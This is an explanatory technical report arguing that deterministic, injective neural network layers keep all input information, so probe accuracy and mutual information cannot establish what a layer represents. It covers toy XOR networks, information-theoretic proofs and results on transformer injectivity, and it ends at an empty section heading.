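# Pervasive correlation and the triviality of Shannon information in deterministic neural networks

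## What it means for a layer to carry information

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and sends a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its layer state. In a large language model, the state contains thousands of numbers for every word, and engineers did not choose what any of them would represent.

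Researchers often study what a layer state represents by training a probe, a separate model that learns to predict some property from the layer states while the network stays fixed. One such property is part of speech. The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "we love cheese", and only the rest of the sentence shows which it is. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ran sentences in eleven languages through BERT, a language model that gives each word a state depending on the whole sentence, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from that state. When such a probe does well, people say that the network "encodes" part of speech.

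Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) give a cleaner case in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. The model never saw a board, yet probes could read from its layer states whether a tile was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues took an accurate probe as a sign that the activations encode the board, then ran further experiments to check. This way of reasoning has changed little since. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high probe accuracy to show that the information is present, but warns that the network may never use it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, criticizes the common practice of saying that a model represents a variable if its hidden states predict it.

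This inference has a mathematical problem. Many networks add no random noise and map different inputs to different states at every layer. Each layer of such a network holds all the information in the input, whatever the weights are, so we can know that a layer holds information about nouns or game boards without examining it.

### The information-only criterion

An information-only criterion is any rule that determines what a state represents from statistical dependence alone, regardless of how the rest of the network uses the state. The mutual information I(T;Y) between a layer state T and a property Y is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Under the absolute form of the criterion, T represents Y if I(T;Y) is high, and under the comparative form, T represents Y if I(T;Y) is higher than the information T carries about rival properties.

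*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences talk about representation, describes a very permissive relative of the absolute form. At this "Level 1", a state represents whatever it carries information about, however little. Any non-constant function of some data then represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues do not think this is a mistake, and it suits much work in machine learning, where "representation" often just means a hidden layer's activity. But Level 1 cannot be used to identify what a state is about when the state depends on many things. Their example is a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. At Level 1, the cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of surface texture, all at once.

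The comparative form is meant to single out one of these properties. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues imagine an experimenter looking for the brain's response to the ripeness of apples. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones do not, a response that tracks only colour will also carry information about ripeness, and an experimenter who doesn't measure colour will report a ripeness signal. The remedy is to add a variety of apple that can be both green and ripe, and see whether the response follows colour or ripeness. Pohl and colleagues also want evidence that the brain uses the signal, so they don't treat information alone as sufficient. Their example shows how the comparison is supposed to separate correlated properties, and that it can only rule out the alternatives the experimenter includes.

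### Entropy, mutual information and what a probe measures

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Pimentel and colleagues estimated an entropy of 3.61 bits for the sixteen part-of-speech labels in their English data. Sixteen equally common labels would have 4 bits.

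Conditional entropy, H(Y|T), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once T is known. A fair eight-sided die has 3 bits of entropy, and someone who learns whether the roll was odd or even still has 2 bits to go. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

For the die and its parity, the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so if smoke carries information about fire, fire carries as much about smoke. It is also an average, so a single observation can increase uncertainty. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* give an example with two fair coins. The event "at least one head" has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Learning that one particular coin came up tails raises the entropy to 1 bit, because the event now depends only on the other coin. Learning that it came up heads reduces the entropy to zero. The average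 over the two cases is half a bit, and it can never exceed the original entropy.

A network is deterministic if, once its weights are fixed, the input alone determines every layer state. Most language models in use are deterministic in this sense, even though they give different answers to the same question, because the randomness enters only after the last layer, when the software draws the next word from a list of probabilities. A network that added a random number to each state would not be deterministic. A map is injective if it sends different inputs to different outputs, so that someone with the output could in principle recover the input. Doubling a number is injective, but rounding to the nearest whole number is not, because 2.3 and 2.4 both become 2.

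An ideal probe would report I(T;Y) exactly, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) observes, but computing it requires the true probability of each label given each state, and nobody has that. A real probe supplies its own guess at those probabilities, q(y|t). Researchers train it to minimise its cross-entropy, H_q(Y|T), the average of −log₂ q(y|t) over the correct labels. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

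H_q(Y|T) = H(Y|T) + (average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones)

The divergence term is never negative. A probe's cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true conditional entropy, and subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|T)

For English, the BERT probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits. The state therefore carries at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits, though both figures are estimates from a finite body of text. A probe that predicts well can show that the information is present, but a poor result is inconclusive, because the information may be absent or the probe may have failed to find it.

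The same experiment shows that probe scores are not mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues also probed fastText vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Under a mild assumption, a BERT state determines which word it belongs to, so it carries at least as much information as the word's fixed vector. Yet the estimate from BERT was slightly lower in six of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

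They also concluded that there is no reason to prefer simple probes when estimating mutual information, because a better probe always gives a tighter bound. This went against the practice of many researchers, who prefer simple probes because they fear that a powerful one will learn the task by itself instead of reading it off the state. Most people still have this worry, so they must want something from a probe other than an estimate of mutual information.

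### A network with two inputs

A very small network makes all of this checkable by hand. The input X consists of two fair bits, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 with equal chance and independent of the other. The property Y is their exclusive or, XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The network has a single layer, and its state is one number:

t = x1 + 0.5·x2

| x1 | x2 | t | Y = x1 XOR x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
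| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The four inputs give four different values of t, so the map is injective and t determines Y. H(Y|T) is therefore zero, and I(T;Y) equals H(Y), which is 1 bit. By the absolute form of the criterion, the state represents XOR as well as any state could.

The usual linear probe, logistic regression, predicts a probability that rises or falls steadily with t. The labels along the line run 0, 1, 1, 0, so tilting the probability either way helps at one end and hurts at the other, and the best the probe can do is answer 50% for every input. Its cross-entropy is then 1 bit, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information of 1 − 1 = 0 bits, although the true value is 1 bit. A probe that first measures how far t lies from 0.75 gets every case right, because the two inputs with Y = 1 lie close to that midpoint and the other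 two lie far from it. Both probes are applied to the same state, so the mutual information is the same and only the decoder differs.

The comparative form does no better here. The state determines x1, since t is at least 1 exactly when x1 is 1, and it also determines x2. It carries one full bit about each of the three properties, so the comparison ranks them equally.

The comparative criterion would not end in a tie if the network lost information. If the weight on x2 were 1 instead of 0.5, the state would be x1 + x2. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) would both give the value 1, so the map would no longer be injective. The state would still determine XOR and so carry a full bit about it. But a state of 1 would not show which input was on, so the state would carry only half a bit about x1 and half a bit about x2. The criterion would then pick XOR, which looks reasonable because the layer has discarded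 information that XOR does not need.

### Why later layers cannot add information

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a variable can keep or reduce its information about something else but never increase it. It applies to any chain Y, X, T in which T depends on Y only by way of X. Lecture notes from TTIC, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, define such a chain by the condition that its two ends are independent once the middle is known. They also point out that a chain in one direction is a chain in the other. It makes no difference, then, whether Y comes before X, as a cat comes before its photograph, or is something computed from X, as XOR is. In either case:

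I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

In a network where each layer is computed from the previous one, the information about Y cannot increase from one layer to the next. It stays the same when the map between them is injective. This limit alone allows large losses, but proofs for common kinds of network show that there are typically none.

The theorem does not take into account how easy information is to read, although most people would call making it easier progress. Baker and colleagues mention the retina, whose output already contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no simple decoder could read. The later visual areas of the brain make it easy to read. Insofar as they work only from what the retina sends, they cannot hold more information about the object than the retina did.

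### Two sources of correlation

A layer state is statistically dependent on a huge number of properties at once, which is called pervasive correlation in this report. The dependence has two sources, and remedies for one do not always work on the other.

A property is input-fixed if the input alone determines it. Examples are XOR, the number of vowels in a sentence, and the state of an Othello board. Li and colleagues note that a short program can compute the board from the moves, and Garg accordingly sets the highest possible probe score for the board at exactly 1. For an input-fixed property Y of an input X, H(Y|X) is zero, and an injective layer carries all of Y's entropy. There are a great many such properties, nearly all of no interest. Four possible inputs allow sixteen yes-or-no properties, fourteen of them not constant, and each additional input doubles the total.

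Other properties belong to the world and merely correlate with the input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. He remarks that almost everything correlates with almost everything else, so he makes positive mutual information only one of four conditions on representation. Text is full of such correlations. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the "imprint" that the world has left on language through writers' contact with the things they wrote about.

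Garg's reanalysis of published probes shows how well the raw input alone can predict what probes find in a model's states. Earlier work had found that a language model's states predict the map coordinates of named places. Garg predicted the coordinates of places around the world from short runs of letters in their names alone, with an R² of 0.61 (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, with 1 as perfect). The published probes did much better than that. But for a user's age, gender, education and social status, a classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversation scored between 92% and 98%, as good as the probes on the model's states. These conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, and the classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on conversations from one model and tested it on another's.

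The drop is typical of worldly correlation, whose strength depends on how the data were generated. Garg shows this clearly with small networks trained to pool the results of several studies, a task that requires inferring the true spread between the studies. The input does not include that spread, and the reported results only hint at it. A probe for the spread reached an R² of 0.64 on one kind of data and 0.34 on another, but the best possible prediction from the full input also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40. The network recovered about 85% of what was available in both cases.

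The distinction between the two sources is less clear in practice than in theory. Two users of different ages can type the same message, so age is not input-fixed. But in a data set where no message occurs twice, each message comes with exactly one age. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, note that researchers usually substitute the data set for the unknown true distribution. With that substitution, and no repeated messages, the input determines every label in the data set, worldly or not.

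When two properties are correlated in the world, we can find or make data that separates them, such as green apples that are ripe. In the two-bit network, the properties are already separate. The bits x1 and x2 are independent of each other, and each is independent of their XOR, so the state's information about one of the three can't be explained by a correlation with another. The state still carries full information about all three because it carries the whole input.

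If every layer holds all the information about the board, it is hard to say what the Othello probes found in any one of them. Li and colleagues put the same kind of probe on each of the model's eight layers. The error rate was 11.3% at the first layer and 1.7% at the seventh. By the data processing inequality, the seventh layer cannot contain more information about the board than the list of moves does. If the layers are injective, the first contains exactly as much as the seventh, so mutual information cannot measure what changed between them.

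## Proofs that deterministic layers keep all the information

The Othello argument depends on the layers being injective. For many kinds of network, we can prove that the layers are injective without knowing anything about what the network has learned, using only the data processing inequality and some elementary geometry.

### When the inequality becomes an equality

Suppose again that T depends on Y only by way of X. We can count the information that X and T together carry about Y in two orders, starting with either one and then adding whatever the other contributes:

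I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;T|X)

I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T)

The term I(Y;T|X) is the information that T adds about Y for someone who already knows X. It is zero, because the layer computes T from X and nothing else. Setting the two lines equal gives:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T)

A layer loses exactly I(Y;X|T) of the input's information about Y, which is the information the input X would still add once the layer state T is known. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(Y;T) cannot exceed I(Y;X). Xie's lecture slides, *Lecture 4*, give this proof.

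If the map from X to T is injective, the state T determines the input X, so X adds no information about any property Y once T is known. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove the same result by applying the data processing inequality twice. Going from X to T can't add information about Y, and neither can going back from T to X with the inverse function. Since the two steps together return X, neither loses any information about Y.

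Conversely, a layer that loses no information about any property must be injective on the inputs that can occur, because one such property is the identity of the input. But a layer can merge inputs and still keep all the information about one particular property. In Xie's example of a bent coin tossed many times, the number of heads keeps all the information about the coin's bias, although it omits the order of the tosses.

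### The two-input network, in bits

The small network with t = x1 + 0.5·x2 is injective, so I(X;T) is the full 2 bits, and t keeps the full bit about XOR. Yet a single threshold on t gets XOR right for at most three of the four inputs, because the correct answer changes twice as t increases and a threshold's answer can change only once. For example, the rule "answer 1 if t is above 0.25" fails at t = 1.5. The decoder loses information when it reduces t to this yes-or-no answer, which carries only about 0.31 bits about XOR.

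With both weights equal to 1, the state is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so I(X;T) falls to 1.5 bits, while I(XOR;T) stays at 1 bit.

A third network could feed the original t into further layers that compute t′ = 2·XOR + x1. The four inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) then give 0, 2, 3 and 1. The four values are still different, so the extra layers neither add nor lose information. But the rule "answer 1 if t′ is above 1.5" now gives the correct XOR for all four inputs.

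| State | I(X;T) | I(XOR;T) | I(x1;T) | XOR correct with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 0.5·x2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 of 4 |
| x1 + x2 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 3 of 4 |
| 2·XOR + x1 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 of 4 |

The first and last rows are a problem for a criterion based only on information, because the states differ in a way that would matter to any later layer, but every mutual information is the same.

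In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) built pairs of classifiers with this feature. In one pair, both outputs carry all the information about the class and the same (infinite) information about the input, but only one output separates the classes at a threshold of ½. When that threshold was added as a final step, that classifier kept all its information about the class and the other kept none.

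They also compared two single-unit networks that have the same information score but differ in how well they handle noise. Inputs of one class lie close to the horizontal axis, between 0 and ½, and inputs of the other lie close to the vertical axis, between ½ and 1. One unit adds the two coordinates, and the other takes only the vertical one. If noise moves an input of the second class down to (0, 0.4), the adding unit gives 0.4, which is below its cut-off of 0.5, so it misclassifies the input. The other unit can use a cut-off of 0.25, so it classifies the input correctly.

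### Almost all weights

The merging in the middle row of the table required a special choice of weights. For general weights w1 and w2, the state of the small network is one of four numbers: 0, w1, w2 and w1 + w2. Two of them coincide only if w1 = 0, w2 = 0, w1 = w2 or w1 = −w2. On a graph with w1 on one axis and w2 on the other, these exceptions are four straight lines. Lines have no area, so weights drawn at random from a bell curve fall on one with probability zero. Mathematicians therefore call the map injective for "almost all" weights.

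The same reasoning works for any list of distinct inputs, even an endless one. Suppose a layer has only one unit, which multiplies each entry of the input x by a weight and adds up the results to give one number, w·x. Two different inputs x and x′ give the same number only if w·(x − x′) = 0, which means that the list of weights w is perpendicular to x − x′. The weights that meet this condition form a flat slice through the space of all possible weights, which has zero volume. There is one such slice for each pair of inputs. If we can number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can number the pairs too, and all the slices together still have zero volume. So almost every choice of weights gives every input a different number.

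The unit then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to its sum. If this function always increases, as tanh and sigmoid do, different sums give different outputs. The layer's outputs are then distinct points, so the same argument applies to each later layer.

Even a narrow layer can keep all the information about the input. If the list of possible inputs is countable, a single unit can give each one a different value, since there are uncountably many real numbers. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) write in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that such networks can store the input in "arbitrarily fine variations" of the state. One network they discuss takes 4,096 different inputs, which is 12 bits if all are equally likely, and passes them through layers of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. For almost all weights, the final two units still carry all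 12 bits.

So for discrete inputs I(X;T) equals H(X), and I(Y;T) equals I(Y;X) for every property Y. Both are constant whatever the weights, which is why Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call the mutual information "vacuous" in their review of the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. That theory held that a network learns to classify partly by discarding irrelevant information about its input during training. But I(X;T) cannot fall in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions. The decreases that researchers had plotted came from their estimation methods, such as binning activations.

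A result that holds for "almost all weights" allows exceptions with zero total volume, and training does not choose weights at random. For example, exactly equal weights would suit a network that learns to count how many of its inputs are on, but such a network gives different inputs the same output. Training starts from random weights and takes finite steps, so it seems unlikely to land exactly on an exception, but this needs its own proof. Researchers have since proved it for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

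### Continuous inputs

If the input is continuous, such as an exact temperature, I(X;T) is usually infinite. An exact number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many binary digits, and if all values are equally likely, each digit carries one bit of information. A noiseless copy keeps every digit, so it shares infinitely many bits with the original.

Amjad and Geiger proved that, under fairly general conditions, every layer has infinite mutual information with the input for almost all weights. Part of the input's distribution must spread smoothly over some region. The activation function must either have a slope that is always positive, as tanh and sigmoid do, or be "bi-Lipschitz", which means that it stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed limits. Leaky ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and scales negative ones down, is bi-Lipschitz.

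An earlier, simpler argument required the state to have a continuous distribution. This rules out layers wider than the input, because their states lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the layer's space. Amjad and Geiger avoided this requirement by tracking the correlation dimension, which measures how fast the probability that two random draws lie within a small distance of each other falls as that distance shrinks. A discrete variable has correlation dimension zero, whereas the input here has a positive one that stays positive from layer to layer, so no layer's state is discrete.

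Results showing that I(X;T) is infinite often appear beside results showing that T keeps all the information in X, but the first does not imply the second. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and t = x1 + x2, then I(X;T) is infinite. But t carries no information about whether x1 is larger than x2, which is one bit of information about the input, because swapping x1 and x2 leaves t unchanged. Making one weight slightly larger would help only slightly. A narrow layer can therefore lose a lot of information when its inputs are truly continuous. A layer at least as wide as its input, with a strictly increasing activation, loses none for almost all weights.

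How much this matters depends on whether a network's inputs are truly continuous. Text and digital images are both discrete. Geiger (2020) points out in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers treat as continuous for convenience. The constant value is therefore the relevant one for the inputs that networks actually get.

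### ReLU and step functions

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It can therefore merge inputs over a whole region of weights. In the small network, subtracting 0.75 and then applying ReLU gives 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75 for the four inputs. The inputs (0,0) and (0,1) have merged, so I(X;T) is 1.5 bits and I(XOR;T) drops to half a bit. Subtracting 0.7 or 0.8 would merge the same two inputs, so the merger does not depend on choosing exactly 0.75.

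Step functions lose more information because they output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten step units has at most 1,024 possible states, so it can carry at most 10 bits.

Amjad and Geiger showed how the mutual information changes with the weights. They used a network with one input and two ReLU units, whose combined output is flat up to a point a, rises over a short interval, and is flat again. With discrete inputs, I(X;T) stays constant as a changes until an input crosses between a flat part and the slope, and then it jumps. With continuous inputs that fall in separate clusters, the information is finite if the slope lies in a gap between clusters and infinite if it overlaps one. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved that, for any ReLU network, infinitely many continuous input distributions leave only finite information in a layer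 about the input beyond what the label accounts for.

In wide layers with random weights, though, losses of this kind are extremely unlikely. Two different inputs merge only if every unit in the layer gives zero for both (or the same positive number, which has probability zero). If a unit's weights are as likely to be positive as negative, and it adds no constant, this happens with probability at most ½. With 100 independent units, the probability is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A million inputs make about 500 billion pairs, and the chance that any pair merges is less than one in a quintillion. So an untrained ReLU network of ordinary width also keeps its inputs apart, although this proof allows a tiny chance of a merger, unlike the proof for tanh.

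### Coin-flip labels

If we label each of a thousand different photographs by a coin flip and pass them through a network whose layers keep them distinct, each layer state belongs to exactly one photograph and so determines its label. On this data set I(Y;T) therefore equals H(Y), which is about 1 bit. If half of the photographs show cats, the state also carries about 1 bit about whether a photograph shows a cat, and neither result requires training.

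The same thing that happens with coins happened to users' ages in a data set without repeated messages. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) note in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that most real classification data sets have no repeated inputs.

The layer carries the bit about the coins even though a probe would do no better than chance on new photographs. If nobody has flipped a coin for a new photograph, it has no label to predict. But suppose we flipped a coin for every possible digital photograph and recorded the results. An injective layer would then carry the full bit about every photograph's label, yet a probe trained on a thousand examples would still fail on new ones. Testing on new inputs shows whether a probe can learn a pattern from limited data, not whether the information is there.

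Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that for one important property, the layers of a good classifier must tie even if they are not injective. The property is the label that the network is trained to predict. Call the network's final answer Ŷ. Applying the data processing inequality at each layer gives:

H(Y) ≥ I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

If the answers are nearly always right, I(Y;Ŷ) is close to H(Y), and everything in between is trapped. We can put a number on "close" with Fano's inequality, which Xie's slides also prove. For a property with m possible values, and a decoder that errs with probability e:

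H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(m − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Take a classifier with ten equally common classes and a 1% error rate. The label has 3.32 bits of entropy, and at most 0.11 of them can be missing from the final answer. Every layer, from the first to the last, therefore carries at least 3.21 bits about the class. This covers ReLU networks and noisy ones. It means that if a layer-by-layer comparison shows the class "emerging" halfway up an accurate network, the comparison is measuring something other than mutual information.

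### What a perfect probe would teach us

Pimentel and colleagues applied this reasoning to probes for grammar in BERT. In their notation, T is the linguistic label, such as a word's part of speech, not a layer state. S is the sentence, and BERT(S) is the sequence of states BERT produces, one for each word.

Their argument assumes that no two of BERT's states are the same, whether they come from different sentences or from different positions in one sentence. They call the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences, while the space of possible states is uncountable. They add that if every state were drawn at random from a bell curve, the probability of ever drawing the same one twice would be zero.

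It follows that BERT is a bijection, a one-to-one correspondence, between sentences and the sequences of states it produces for them. It therefore has an inverse, written BERT⁻¹, that turns the states back into the sentence. The theorem takes two uses of the data processing inequality:

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S)), which means BERT's states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Under the uniqueness assumption, this is true even of a single word's state, because that state is enough to identify the whole sentence.

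Pimentel and colleagues then asked what a perfect probe could find. Researchers usually compare a probe's score against a baseline, for example a probe that sees only the word and not its sentence. If W is the word, a perfect pair of probes would report the difference:

I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S|W)

This is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's part of speech once we know the word. It is large for words like "love" and zero for words like "the". It is a property of English, not of BERT, so any network with unique states would give the same value, trained or untrained. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe gives insights about language but not about the representation, and that if probing means estimating mutual information, looking for syntax in BERT's states is "nonsensical".

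The weak point is the assumption that every sentence has its own state. Counting shows that there are enough possible states for this, but not that a particular network assigns them that way. The equal-weights network had all the real numbers available and still mapped two inputs to the same value. The comparison with random draws doesn't prove the assumption either, because training doesn't draw states at random. Still, the projection argument makes the assumption look reasonable, and the later proof for trained transformers gives it considerable support.

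Pimentel and colleagues suggested that researchers study ease of extraction rather than stop probing, though they acknowledged that ease is hard to define. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, for instance, because a probe with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough.

### Where the proofs stop

All of these proofs have conditions, and some of them fail in real networks.

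Most of the proofs use exact real numbers, but computers round. Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore this. A number stored in 32 bits has at most 2³² values, so it can carry at most 32 bits of information. A sequence of ten words, each equally likely to be any of 50,000, has 156 bits, so a single stored number cannot hold it, despite the projection argument. But a layer of a thousand such numbers can carry up to 32,000 bits. With rounding, the proofs no longer guarantee that a layer keeps all the information, but this doesn't mean that any is lost. Kawaguchi and colleagues treat the finite case as the natural one for digital computers. In that case the mutual information is always finite, but it can still equal the full entropy of the input.

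They also assume that there is no noise. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a formula for a bell-curve signal with bell-curve noise added to it:

I(X;X+N) = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

Without noise the information is infinite, but it is 3.3 bits if the signal's variance is 100 times that of the noise. A little noise is enough to make the information finite and, in a network, dependent on the weights. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to their networks for this reason. Some networks use randomness in training, such as dropout, which switches off units at random, but engineers normally disable it when the network is in use.

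The proofs also don't guarantee that each part of a layer's state carries all the information the whole state does. Suppose a layer has two units, one copying x1 and the other copying x2. Together they carry a full bit about XOR, but each alone carries none, because knowing one input leaves XOR as uncertain as before. With random weights and a strictly increasing activation, the projection argument does show that each unit carries all the information. However, ReLU units output zero for many inputs, and training may make units specialise, so a claim that a single unit carries some information can be false even though the same claim about the whole layer is often guaranteed to be true.

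Finally, the input in the theorem must be what the state depends on. BERT reads a whole sentence at once, but most current language models are causal, so the state at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. A causal model has the same state at "love" in "love is blind" as in "love thy neighbour", because it has read only that word. The uniqueness assumption, as Pimentel and colleagues state it, is therefore false for causal models. It can still hold for the text up to each word. If it does, the state at a word carries all the information in that text, but only as much information about later words as that text provides.

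### Proving that information is absent

Mutual information is still useful despite these limits, because if a layer lacks information about a property, neither that layer nor any later layer computed only from its state can represent the property.

A failed probe can't prove that a state is missing information about a property, so a proof needs facts about the network or its inputs. Finding two inputs that give the same state but differ in the property is enough. In the equal-weights network, (0,1) and (1,0) give the same state but differ in x1. No decoder, however complex, can tell them apart, so the best possible decoder for x1 is right on three of the four inputs.

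Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate for every decoder when a layer state carries too few bits to identify a feature of the input. Suppose a layer state carries 2 bits about which of a chessboard's 64 squares holds a piece, and all squares are equally likely. Locating the piece takes 6 bits. By a simpler form of the inequality, any decoder's error rate is at least (6 − 2 − 1)/6, or one half. The argument applies to a layer with only two step-function units, which can carry at most 2 bits about anything.

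In a causal model, the state at each word depends only on that word and the words before it. So when a sentence begins with "love", the state at that word carries no information about whether the writer continued with "is blind" or "thy neighbour", beyond the odds that "love" itself gives. If the model treats "love" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, the difference has to arise at a later word.

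## Recovering the input of a language model from its hidden states

With random weights, two different inputs almost never produce the same hidden state, but training could in principle change the weights so that they do. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this has probability zero for decoder-only transformers, the causal design used by GPT-2, Llama and most current language models.

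A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state. If the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, then with probability one, every prompt up to the model's maximum length has its own last-token state. The state at the end of a thousand-word prompt is therefore enough to identify every word in it, and by the reasoning of Pimentel and colleagues, it carries all the information the prompt contains about anything.

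### How the proof works

Two prompts collide if they give the same last-token state. In the small network with two inputs, (0,1) and (1,0) collide when the weights lie on the line w1 = w2. A transformer can have billions of weights, and its states depend on them in a much more complicated way, so the weights that make two prompts collide need not form such a simple set.

The proof works because the state is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any setting of the weights it equals a power series (a polynomial with infinitely many terms). Sums, products and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is any finite chain of them, which covers every part of a standard transformer. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout a region, however small, is zero everywhere. ReLU is not real-analytic, which is why it can merge inputs over a whole region of weights.

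For two prompts, let h be the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights. Either h is zero for all weights, or the weights that make it zero have no volume. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. For prompts that end in different tokens, they switch off every layer, so that the last-token state is just the token's embedding (the numbers that the model stores for that token), and give the two tokens different embeddings. For prompts of different lengths, they do the same with the numbers that the model stores for each position.

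When two prompts differ only before the last token, like "love is blind" and "justice is blind", an attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, has to carry the difference to the last token. Nikolaou and colleagues choose the weights of one head so that the last token attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ. A network with these weights would be useless, but it shows that h is not zero everywhere. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the weights that make at least one pair collide have zero total volume, and random starting weights avoid them with probability one.

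That leaves training. One step of gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the model's error and η is the step size. If a step could flatten a whole region of weights onto a surface with no volume, many different starting points might end up on a collision. The determinant of the step's Jacobian matrix measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near a point, and flattening requires it to be zero. This determinant is also real-analytic in the weights, so once again a single example is enough. Nikolaou and colleagues set all the weights to zero, where the determinant comes to:

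(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

Here d is the number of entries in a state, and w is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the correct answer. The length of w is less than 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1, the range the theorem covers. A step can then collapse volume only near a set of weights that itself has zero volume. After any finite number of steps, the weights therefore still have probability zero of producing a collision, even if an adversary picks the training examples at each step.

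Someone can still make a collision on purpose by giving two tokens in the vocabulary exactly the same embedding. Swapping one for the other then changes none of the hidden states.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a small modification that extends the proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities. Under the same assumptions, these probabilities also identify the prompt, so the information about the prompt is preserved until the software samples a token.

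### Which real models meet the conditions

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 widely used models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them were real-analytic. The architecture must also have at least four numbers per state and at least one attention head per layer, which are mild requirements. The theorem about training does not cover BERT, the model Pimentel and colleagues had in mind, because BERT is not causal.

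The conditions on training are harder to meet. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but large models usually train with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight using averages of past gradients. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to Adam and similar optimisers, again assuming exact arithmetic. The extension does not cover gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, or training in low-precision arithmetic, though both are common.

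| Condition | Common practice | Does the proof apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-analytic activation | GELU, SiLU and gated versions of them | Yes, though not to ReLU |
| Continuous random starting weights | Bell curve or uniform | Yes |
| Gradient descent with steps between 0 and 1 | Adam | With von Strauss's extension |
| No clipping | Clipped gradients | No |
| Exact real numbers | 16 bits in training, sometimes 8 or 4 in use | No |

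Strictly speaking, then, the proof probably covers none of the large models in use. That isn't evidence that they have collisions, which would still take an extraordinary coincidence. But computer arithmetic allows only finitely many settings of the weights, and a finite set has no volume, so "probability zero" doesn't mean much for them. In practice, what matters is how far apart the states are compared with the rounding error.

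### Searching for collisions

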